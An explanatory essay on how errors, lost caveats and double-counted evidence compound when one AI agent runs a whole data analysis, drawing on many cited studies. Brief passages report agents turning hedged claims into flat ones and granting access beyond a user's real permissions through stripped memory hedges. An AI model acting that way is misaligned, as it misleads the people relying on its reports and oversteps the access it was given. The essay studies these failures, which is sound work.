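# How errors compound when one AI model generates, runs and summarises an analysis

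## The pipeline, its stages and the terms used

An AI model can now carry out a data analysis from the question to the written answer. The model is a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text, including computer code. On its own it only returns text, so a person who asks it for an analysis script still has to run the script. An agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, run the code it has written and read the results. It repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two such agents. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a typical run. A researcher puts some datasets in a folder, tells the agent the research question, and either outlines a design or asks for something interesting. The agent inspects the data, writes code, tries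 a few preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report.

When one AI model generates, runs and summarises an analysis, the work forms a pipeline, a series of steps that each use the output of the one before. A later step can therefore build on an earlier mistake or guess, and small error rates compound along the pipeline. The pipeline ordinarily has five stages.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
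| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | The question, the data files, any description of the columns | A claim that the data could bear out or contradict |
| Plan | The hypothesis and the structure of the data | The comparison to make, the records to leave out, the statistical test |
| Code and execution | The plan and the raw data | Scripts, cleaned data files, logs, numerical results |
| Interpretation | The numerical results | A statement of what the numbers mean for the hypothesis |
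| Summary | That statement and a selection of the numbers | The report that a person reads |

A handoff is what one stage passes to the next, usually text or a file. It seldom includes the evidence behind it. For example, the plan arrives without the alternatives that the agent dropped, and the summary arrives without the rows of data. That evidence may well survive in the run's artifacts, which are the code, logs, data files and drafts it leaves behind, as distinct from the final report. A reader of the report has to open the artifacts to see it.

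Some systems have deliberately designed handoffs between stages. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a research system of the same name that they ran in public. It has separate agents for ideation, planning, experiment and writing, which exchange work through a shared store of artifacts. The ideation agent passes on a proposal built around one hypothesis, and the planning agent turns it into a machine-readable list of ordered tasks. The experiment agent writes its results to a fixed location, and the writing agent links each central claim to the experiment that supports it before drafting any prose. Automatic checks run at the boundaries, but if a proposal keeps failing its quality check, the system sends the best available draft onward anyway. A single agent on a laptop has no such boundaries unless someone asks for them. It still goes through the five stages, but in one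 long conversation, and the handoff is often just the agent's own earlier text.

### One question taken through the five stages

An invented clinic holds 10,000 appointment records, each from a different patient. The booking software picked some patients at random and sent them a text message the day before the appointment; the others got no message. Each record gives the date, the department, the patient's age, whether a message went out, and whether the appointment was attended, missed, or cancelled by the clinic. The manager gives the file to an agent and asks whether reminder messages reduce missed appointments. In this example, nothing goes wrong.

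The agent reads the column names and writes down the hypothesis that patients who get a message miss a smaller share of appointments than patients who do not. The manager asked an open question, but this hypothesis predicts which group will do better, and no evidence supports it yet.

The next stage is the plan. The manager named no statistical method, so the agent has to pick one, which is fairly common. Pepinsky (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that Claude Code fits whatever model the user specifies and otherwise guesses, "usually correctly". Here the agent decides to leave out appointments that the clinic cancelled, since no patient could have missed those. It also decides to compare the share of appointments missed in the two groups, using a standard test for a difference between two proportions.

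The script drops 400 cancelled appointments and keeps 9,600. Patients missed 14% of the appointments with a message (672 of 4,800) and 16% of those without one (768 of 4,800). The test returns a p-value of 0.006. The run also produces a log of the dropped rows, a cleaned data file and a small table of results.

At the interpretation stage, the agent notes that messages were assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and it attributes the gap of two percentage points to the messages. It gives an uncertainty range of about 0.6 to 3.4 points. In the summary, it writes that reminders cut missed appointments from 16% to 14%, or about one fewer for every 50 messages sent, and the manager may read only that sentence.

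### What the p-value covers, and the errors it misses

A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the messages made no difference. Overall, patients missed 15% of the 9,600 appointments, so with 4,800 in each group, luck would typically move the gap away from zero by about √(0.15 × 0.85 × 2/4,800), or 0.73 percentage points. The observed gap of two points is 2.74 times that, and luck would produce a gap at least that large about six times in a thousand. Reading this as a 99.4% chance that the hypothesis is true is one of several mistakes that the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found across 55 studies, even among people with advanced statistical training.

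Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, known as the 5% threshold. Gunsilius and colleagues formally state the guarantee behind it, which is that when there is no effect, the probability that p ≤ α must not exceed α, for any α between 0 and 1. If a hundred clinics sent reminders that had no effect and each ran one valid test, about five would get a significant result. The guarantee holds for an analysis fixed in advance, but choosing the analysis after looking at the same data can break it. Statisticians study this problem under the name selective inference.

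The p-value also deals only with random error, which falls in either direction by chance and shrinks as data accumulate. Four times as many records would halve the clinic's 0.73 points. Systematic error pushes the result in the same direction every time. Suppose receptionists had chosen whom to message, instead of the software choosing at random, and had favoured younger patients, who keep their appointments more often at this clinic. The gap would then mix the effect of the message with the effect of age, and a million records would only make the wrong answer more precise and its p-value smaller.

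Repeating an agent's run has the same limit. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe a system that carried out psychology studies with human participants. They reran one study five more times from the stage after the research question. The analytical designs differed considerably, but the broad conclusions agreed in all five. This is decent evidence that the conclusion did not depend on one lucky run. However, rerunning the study would not reveal an error in the shared data or a misunderstanding that the models bring to every run.

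*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) separates loud failures, where a script does not run or does not return every result, from silent ones, where it runs but returns a wrong value. An agent that sees an error message can try again, but a silent error triggers no warning and the output looks normal. If one department in the clinic types "Missed" with a capital letter and the script counts only "missed", the script treats those patients as having attended, and the manager still gets two percentages. Silent errors can also arise outside the code, such as when a correct table is misread.

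Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or reporting evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. The term comes from the study of people, but it can describe a pattern in an agent's output without any assumption about what goes on inside the model. The clinic's gap came out at two points, as the hypothesis predicted, and the agent moved on. If the gap had come out at zero, the agent might have gone back to look for a bug. Looking for bugs after a disappointing result is sensible, but looking only then leaves in place any bugs that favour the hypothesis.

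The remedy is a falsification point, which is a step whose result could change the conclusion, and probably would if the conclusion were wrong. Running the clinic's script a second time is not a falsification point, because it returns 14% and 16% whether or not the script is sound. Comparing the average age of the two groups would be one. If the random draw had failed and the messages had gone mostly to the young, the ages would probably differ, and the agent would have to withdraw its causal claim. The significance test is also a falsification point, but only for the possibility that the difference arose by chance. If the reminders had no effect, the test would have given a p-value above 0.05 about 19 times in 20. The run had no falsification point for faults in the data or the code, yet it reached a correct answer, so a correct-looking answer is poor evidence that a run had any.

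### Who looks at the work

In a well-staffed human team, several people would look at the work on the clinic's question. A statistician would see the hypothesis before it became a plan and ask how the clinic decided who got a message. The statistician or an analyst would open the data file before running anything and might notice the stray capital letters. A co-author who knows the clinic could judge from the results table whether 16% is a believable share of missed appointments, and would later check the draft against the table. Finally, a journal reviewer would read the finished paper.

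When one model does everything, the statistician and the co-author no longer check the work, so nobody checks it between stages. A reviewer still checks it if it goes to a journal. In the clinic, the manager takes the reviewer's place at the end of the chain and reads the summary.

Actual teams fall well short of this picture. Statisticians usually run the analyses in medical research, while psychologists typically run their own. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* (Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of psychologists about 697 of their articles, which found that a second person seldom shared in the analysis. In 63% of the articles whose statistics the study's software could read, at least one p-value did not match its own test statistic. Such mismatches were no less common when a second person had shared in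 the analysis. This gives some reason to doubt that restoring the co-author's check would help, but mismatched p-values are mostly reporting slips, and the study did not measure whether a second person catches a bad plan. Review by statisticians is also inconsistent. *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (Hardwicke and Goodman, 2020) reports that, of 107 such journals that answered a 2017 survey, 23% sent every article with quantitative content to a statistical reviewer and 34% did so rarely or never.

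Researchers who use AI for their code mostly check it alone. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, each about one task. Just over half of the accounts (52.8%) described running the generated code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. These are recollections, and people may have checked more than they wrote down. The most common check was running the code to see whether it works, but an agent does this itself, so researchers who hand over the whole pipeline no longer make that check either.

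### Pipelines already in use

An AI agent can now carry out a whole study with ordinary tools. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave the Codex agent an instruction document that set the research area in a sentence or two and left the question open. In five consecutive runs, the agent chose a question, found public data, wrote and ran the analysis on a laptop, and produced a paper. In one run, its question was whether satellite data could detect a year's gains and losses in tree cover. The agent worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 hours before producing each draft, and the records contain no research advice from people. One other model criticised the candidate questions, and another reran the analysis and reviewed the draft.

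Wehr and colleagues' system takes about 17 hours to go from hypothesis to formatted manuscript, with half that time spent on data analysis, and computing costs roughly $114 per study. People specified the available psychological tasks, launched the experiment with its 288 participants, and often picked the best version of a figure. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich is the closest to clinical work. Its agents download public records, estimate the effects of policies and write up the results. The project had generated 1,000 papers by April 2026, according to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), and a language model ranks them.

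The number of papers a system produces does not indicate their quality. FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each, without human intervention during execution. Volunteer experts recruited by Tang and colleagues gave the papers a mean rating of 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance.

Only a minority of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents in early 2026. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 of them in February and March and reported the results in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of those surveyed, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent, defined as more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health, the field nearest to the clinic's question. Just over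 a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs were regular users, more than double the share among tenured professors.

The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited people for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about such tools, so 20% may well overstate regular use at the time. However, the question counted only agents that run from a command line, which could make the figure too low because it missed anyone who used an agent solely through a more general desktop application.

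## How error rates combine across stages

Suppose each of the five stages in the clinic's analysis succeeds 95% of the time. The usual way to judge the whole pipeline is to multiply the stages' success rates, so if n stages each succeed with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^n. That is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, for five stages and about 0.60 for ten. A pipeline of stages that each look reliable would therefore contain an error about 23% of the time with five stages and 40% with ten.

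Small gains in per-step accuracy let a model complete much longer runs without error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the same formula to give the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). With s at one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can take about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can take about 693. Run length matters even in a five-stage pipeline, because an agent may take dozens of steps within a single stage, for example while debugging a script.

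The formula rests on three assumptions: stages fail independently of one another, any error spoils the conclusion, and no later stage repairs it.

If the five stages are not independent but each still fails 5% of the time, the chance of a flawless run can only range from 0.75 to 0.95. It is 0.75 if no two failures ever occur in the same run, and 0.95 if every failure comes from one misreading of the question, so that all five stages fail together or not at all. The formula's 0.77 is close to the bottom of that range, so it is pessimistic when errors cluster. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) suggests that clustering can also push the true figure below p^n, when one wrong assumption causes errors in everything that depends on it. But such a run stopped being flawless at the first error, so the later errors make it worse without lowering the chance of a flawless run.

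### When later stages repair errors

A later stage can sometimes catch an earlier mistake. While writing the clinic's summary, for example, the agent might notice that one department has no missed appointments at all and go back to the script. Let e be the probability that a stage makes an error, and d the probability that any given later stage catches and fixes it. An error at stage i has n − i stages after it, so it escapes them all with probability (1 − d)^(n − i). The chance of a clean result is the product of one term for each stage:

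P(clean) = [1 − e(1 − d)^(n − 1)] × [1 − e(1 − d)^(n − 2)] × … × [1 − e(1 − d)] × [1 − e]

With five stages, e = 0.05 and d = 0.5, this comes to about 0.91. The last term contains no d because no later stage can catch errors in the summary. In this example, the summary accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, and even repairing every earlier error could not raise the result above 0.95.

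| Chance that each later stage fixes an earlier error (d) | Clean result, five stages | Clean result, ten stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The effect of doubling the pipeline's length on the error rate depends on d. If d were one half, the error rate would barely rise, but at one tenth it rises a good deal.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded agent runs on websites and desktop applications and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 (52%) without outside help. Repairs typically took two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, the repair rate ranged from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better still.

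The 52% figure is the chance that an agent repairs an error at any point in the rest of the run, not d, the chance that a single later stage catches it. If four later stages together catch 52% of errors, each catches only about 17% of the errors that reach it, and the five-stage pipeline ends without an error 83% of the time. Even that is probably too high for data analysis. In one of the runs, the agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar and could see on the screen that something was wrong, whereas a script that miscounts appointments gives no visible sign of the error.

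Fixing only some errors also seems to help little. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they fixed all their errors, 21% when they fixed none and 18% when they fixed only some. Agents probably make more errors on harder tasks, which would explain part of this pattern, but the pattern also fits the assumption that one remaining error is enough to make a run fail.

Whether a stage can repair an error depends heavily on what information it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split 120 arithmetic word problems into four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. They planted a wrong value in the first stage's output. When each later stage received only the previous stage's output, three of the four models kept between 23% and 37% of the accuracy they had without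 the fault. When the later stages also received the original problem, the same three kept about 70%. Blanking out the problem's words while keeping its length removed this benefit, so the improvement came from the content. The fourth model solved only 20% of the problems through the pipeline even without the fault, so it had little accuracy to lose. The models were fairly small and ran with reasoning switched off. Still, a handoff usually leaves out the evidence behind it, as in the condition where the models recovered worst.

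Agents may fail to act on evidence of an error even when they have access to it. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors tended to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures cannot be used to estimate d because the sample includes only failed runs, and a run in which an agent acted on the evidence would be less likely to fail. They do show that an error can survive for most of a run despite evidence against it in the record.

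The formula also treats d as the same at every stage, but in practice it tends to fall at later stages. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline in which four agents extract figures from company filings, calculate changes, write a narrative and review it. They altered 346 figures after the first stage, most of them by a large margin. GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the alterations in the first stage's output but only 50.9% in the last stage's. By then, for example, a wrong cost figure had been used to calculate a growth rate, which appeared in a sentence about supply chains.

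Successive checks also catch more of the same errors than the formula assumes. In another version of the pipeline, Singh and Pawar put an automatic check with access to the correct figures at each of the three handoffs. The checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the alterations. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 10.6% would get past all three, but 23.1% did. Together, the second and third checks added only 1.5 percentage points to the share caught by the first. When one model performs every stage, it may likewise miss an error at a later stage because of the same misunderstanding that caused it.

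### When errors lead to more errors

A single agent that does the whole analysis in one conversation keeps the question and the data in its context, which should help it repair mistakes. Its earlier mistakes also stay in the context, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

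The main models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below one half within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. Either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.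 They attribute it to models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong totals is another wrong total.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not get worse in this way. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training by reinforcement learning rewards these models for reaching the right answer, which may weaken their tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The software also deletes their earlier working between turns, so they start each turn more or less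 afresh. Prompting the Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from reducing their accuracy.

They tried three other remedies:

- **Self-verification.** They told models to recheck the previous total before each addition. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck itself.
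- **Shorter context.** Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well. However, a running total depends only on its latest value, whereas an agent analysing the clinic's data may need to know why it dropped 400 rows an hour earlier.
- **Voting.** Taking the majority answer from several attempts helped only slightly. Voting removes random slips, but every attempt reads the same history with the same errors in it.

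Self-conditioning makes flawed runs worse but leaves the chance of a flawless run, p^n, unchanged, because it begins only after the first error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model, not fitted to any data, in which each earlier error raises the error rate of every later step by a fixed amount c. If the rate starts at q, the chance of an error at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t − 1). With ten stages, a starting rate of 5% and a c of ten percentage points, the chance of a flawless run is still 0.60, but a flawed run contains two errors on average instead of 1.2. The extra errors matter because fixing only some of the errors in a run seems to help little.

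*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) found a fairly small effect in a more realistic setting, a text simulation of household tasks called ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, and in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the record. That gap partly reflects task difficulty, since hard tasks also produce more failures. So the researchers paused runs partway, inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the agent continue. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, and the content of the failures accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points of the drop.

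An error can also persist without causing new ones. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B numbered 400 records as it worked through them. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. It still added one at each step, so every later number was 10 too high. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to that count within two steps. The clinic's miscounted department would be the same kind of error, because every calculation after the miscount could be correct.

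Deleting a mistake from an agent's history is risky when its effects remain elsewhere, such as in a cleaned data file. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue them. The models got 66% of the remaining items right when given a note that named the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when given an empty note. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent storing the right value, but left the wrong value in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

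Current models still do worse on longer chains. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of writing code that simulates three-dimensional scenes, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short tasks. The test does not separate the effect of self-conditioning from the greater difficulty of longer tasks.

### What the amplification factors measure

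*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of agent teams by researchers at Google and MIT, reports much larger figures for the growth of errors. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. A single agent has an error amplification factor of 1 by definition. The reported factor is 17.2 for teams whose agents work independently, and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checks the agents' work.

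These trace-level factors are estimates, based on the amount of text in the records of the runs, of how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. They do not mean that independent teams got 17 times as many answers wrong. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times their failure rate. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centrally coordinated ones.

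The study does not measure a sequential chain either. Its independent agents work in parallel on the same task, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them, so no agent builds on another's mistake. The comparison does favour having a checking step, but the coordinator that does the checking also divides up the work, so the benefit may not come from checking alone. The amplification factor on its own did not significantly predict success once other features of the teams were taken into account.

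### When p^n overstates the danger

In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe a ten-stage system for reviewing medical studies. They calculate the same 0.60 but argue that the formula substantially overstates the problem, because people correct errors at set points, ordinary statistical software does some of the work, and many errors do not spread. Their argument rests on the system's design, as they have not yet measured its accuracy.

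Errors compound more slowly if some of them never affect the conclusion. If only one error in five does, a 5% error rate per stage becomes an effective rate of 1%, and the chance that the conclusion is unaffected after ten stages is about 0.90. Singh and Pawar's pipeline offers some evidence that errors can drop out along the way. Even with no checks, 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final reports, although growth rates calculated from them may have remained.

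The objection holds when the conclusion does not depend on the mistake, or when a later stage recalculates the answer from the source. A misspelt department name on the clinic's chart is harmless, but the stray capital letter affects the count behind both percentages, and the later stages read the results table instead of the raw file.

An error can also do harm without causing further errors. In Lin and Yeh's example, the model wrongly rejects a study, so the later stages never include it. The combined result may then be wrong, especially if the wrongly rejected studies have something in common, such as finding no effect.

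The formula can also be too optimistic if p comes from testing each stage on its own. Sinha and colleagues found that models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks, but much worse when they had to do both and keep a running total. Bu and colleagues found a similar loss in their pipeline before they planted any fault. Qwen3-14B solved 83% of the problems in a single call, but 57% when it worked through four stages that each saw only the previous output. Two of the other three models also did worse in the pipeline, and the third showed no clear difference.

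## How a tentative hypothesis comes to be treated as fact

A pipeline can go wrong even when every number in it is right, if a later stage treats an early guess as an established result. Suppose the clinic's agent, while still planning its analysis, looks at one department's records and finds that patients who got a message missed fewer appointments. It notes that reminders may work, that the figures come from a single department, and that it has not yet checked how the software chose whom to message. The next stage receives only "reminders work", without the caveats or the figures needed to judge the claim.

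### What the handoff leaves out

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence laundering" to mean passing a shaky decision to the next stage without any sign of how uncertain it was. The handoff looks the same whether the agent was almost evenly split between two plans or quite sure of one. The next stage can still inspect the plan and find it weak, but it cannot tell how close the choice was. The paper is mostly an argument, but in one experiment all the models became less overconfident about earlier output when the handoff included a signal of uncertainty.

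*LProp* (2026) points out that describing uncertainty in detail makes the input to later steps longer and more expensive, while a compact description loses the details.

Models can also make a claim sound more certain when they reword it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version sounded more certain than the original. Most of the five were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. With radiology sentences, the effect grew over repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The percentages are rough because people agree only loosely on how certain a sentence sounds, but the judging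 model tracked the average human rating better than a typical individual did.

A missing hedge can change what an agent does. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested agents that granted or refused access requests using a stored memory that wrongly described a user as an administrator. When the memory stated this flatly, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it said "probably an admin", two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. The word "reportedly" gave much less protection, and most models treated it like a flat statement.

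Kwon also found that two commercial memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, remove such hedges when they condense conversations into stored facts. In four test conversations, Alice really was an administrator at the time, but her access was later reduced in a session that was not passed to the tools. The agent then granted requests that exceeded her real access. These made up 69% of all requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Labelling a memory as unverified helped with some models and had no effect with others. These tests are small and hand-built, but they suggest that a handoff should keep the original tentative wording instead of adding a warning to a confident sentence.

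A handoff can preserve an objection but drop the requirement to resolve it before continuing. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a record that still mentions a missing security approval but no longer makes the approval a condition for sending the document. The next agent can read the remark and send the document anyway. In the clinic, the plan might likewise mention the unchecked random draw as background.

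A stored conclusion also discourages the tests that could overturn it. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent that has noted that an online service failed becomes less likely to try it again, so it misses the observation that would correct the note.

### Counting the same evidence again

Once a conclusion has lost its evidence, a later stage may count that evidence a second time. Suppose a gap like the one in that department would turn up 60% of the time if reminders work, and 20% of the time if they make no difference. The evidence is then three times likelier if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

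odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

An agent that starts out 50% confident that reminders work has odds of 1 to 1. The department's figures raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The interpretation stage then receives "reminders work" and treats it as further evidence, although it rests on the same figures. The odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If the summary stage does the same, they become 27 to 1, or 96%, even though no new evidence has come in since the belief stood at 75%.

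When the agent reads the department's figures a second time, it should multiply its odds that reminders work by 1, leaving them unchanged, because the figures will be the same whether or not they do.

Out of a hundred hypotheses that started at 50% and gained evidence of this strength, about 25 would be false, but a reader who trusted the final figure would expect only about four. Recounting can also make a true hypothesis look false. If the first department's data happened to point the other way with equal strength, belief would fall to 25%, and two recounts would take it to 10% and then 4%. An agent might well drop the idea at that point. Recounting does most harm when the later stages bring no new data. In the clinic, the full 9,600 records would soon outweigh one department.

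Agents seldom write down probabilities as they work, so the calculation only illustrates the mechanism. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured the mechanism directly in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They told models about two sources, each of which gave three reports on a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability a model should give.

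Three copied reports from one source should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 reports. Starting from 50%, one report should raise belief to 65%, while a weight of 2.9 would raise it to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the copies almost exactly right, and GPT-6 Luna tended to give them too little weight. Haiku and Luna ran without reasoning, which may account for some of the difference.

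Telling the models to count each source once brought Haiku closer to the right answer when the reports were copies, but took it further away when they were independent. It also made Opus and Sol worse on independent reports, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

A later stage in a pipeline usually isn't told whether the reports it receives come from one source, and each stage rewords what it receives. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models with 80 false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one news report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and fell to zero when a note explained that the copies came from one source. When the three reports were worded differently, Gemini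 accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36% when a note said they were rewrites of one story. These models are old now. Different wording is sometimes a sign of independent reporting, but in a pipeline it usually comes from one stage paraphrasing another.

A model may also recognise that two pieces of evidence share an origin but fail to use that fact when combining them. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 papers on three medical claims. When asked which of two new papers came from an independent trial, it chose correctly in all ten attempts for each claim. In separate calls that asked it to combine the evidence, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent support in all five attempts for each claim. For each of two further claims, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four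 out of five attempts to none.

An agent could keep a similar record of which data support each belief. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. Without the protocol, the agent planned tests and collected evidence but never wrote down a belief and updated it. In the clinic, such a record would show that two increases in confidence were based on data from the same department, and a later stage could detect the repetition.

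### Choosing tests

Double counting gives existing evidence too much weight. Confirmation bias can also affect which tests an agent runs, which evidence it finds and how it interprets the results. Researchers have studied these three forms of confirmation bias with quite different experiments.

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason ran the classic experiment on how people choose tests of a hypothesis. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will learn that it fits, as does every similar triple. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because that triple fits the rule but not the guess.

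Wason calculated the ratio of tests that contradicted a person's current guess to tests that fitted it. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six people who got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. In the end, 21 of the 29 found the rule.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the task to eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without reasoning. Each model played 80 games. A game started from a triple that fitted four different rules, such as "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest", one of which was the hidden rule. The model then alternated between stating its guess and proposing a triple, for up to 45 rounds. To classify each proposed triple, the researchers had another model translate the guess into a short program, which they ran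 on the triple.

All eleven models proposed more tests that were compatible with their guesses than tests that were incompatible. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and the share of games in which a model found the rule ranged from 6% to 73%. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Reasoning also helped, but apparently not by making models challenge their guesses. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 33% of games without reasoning and 41% with it, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

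The researchers then tried two prompts borrowed from studies of people. In Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In Dual-Goal, they asked the model to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The feedback on each triple was "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a triple that didn't fit DAX was an example of MED rather than a failure.

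With these prompts, the average discovery rate rose from 42% to 56% for the six models that ran with reasoning. For the five that ran without it, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

A better choice of tests may not have produced the whole gain. Several models also wrote more under the new prompts, which gave them more room to work through the problem. QwQ-32B found the rule in 59% of games with Think-in-Opposites, up from 50%, although its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37.

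The habit seems to carry over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own Think-in-Opposites games and then gave it competition mathematics problems, with up to five more tries after a wrong answer. It eventually solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% before the training. The larger Qwen3-32B gained too little to rule out chance.

A preference for compatible tests is not always a bias. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that such a test can disprove a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. For example, if the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "numbers going up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it disproves the guess. Their argument applies less to Wason's experiment, where the true rule was broader than the usual guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues kept his design because their hidden rules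 were generally broad as well.

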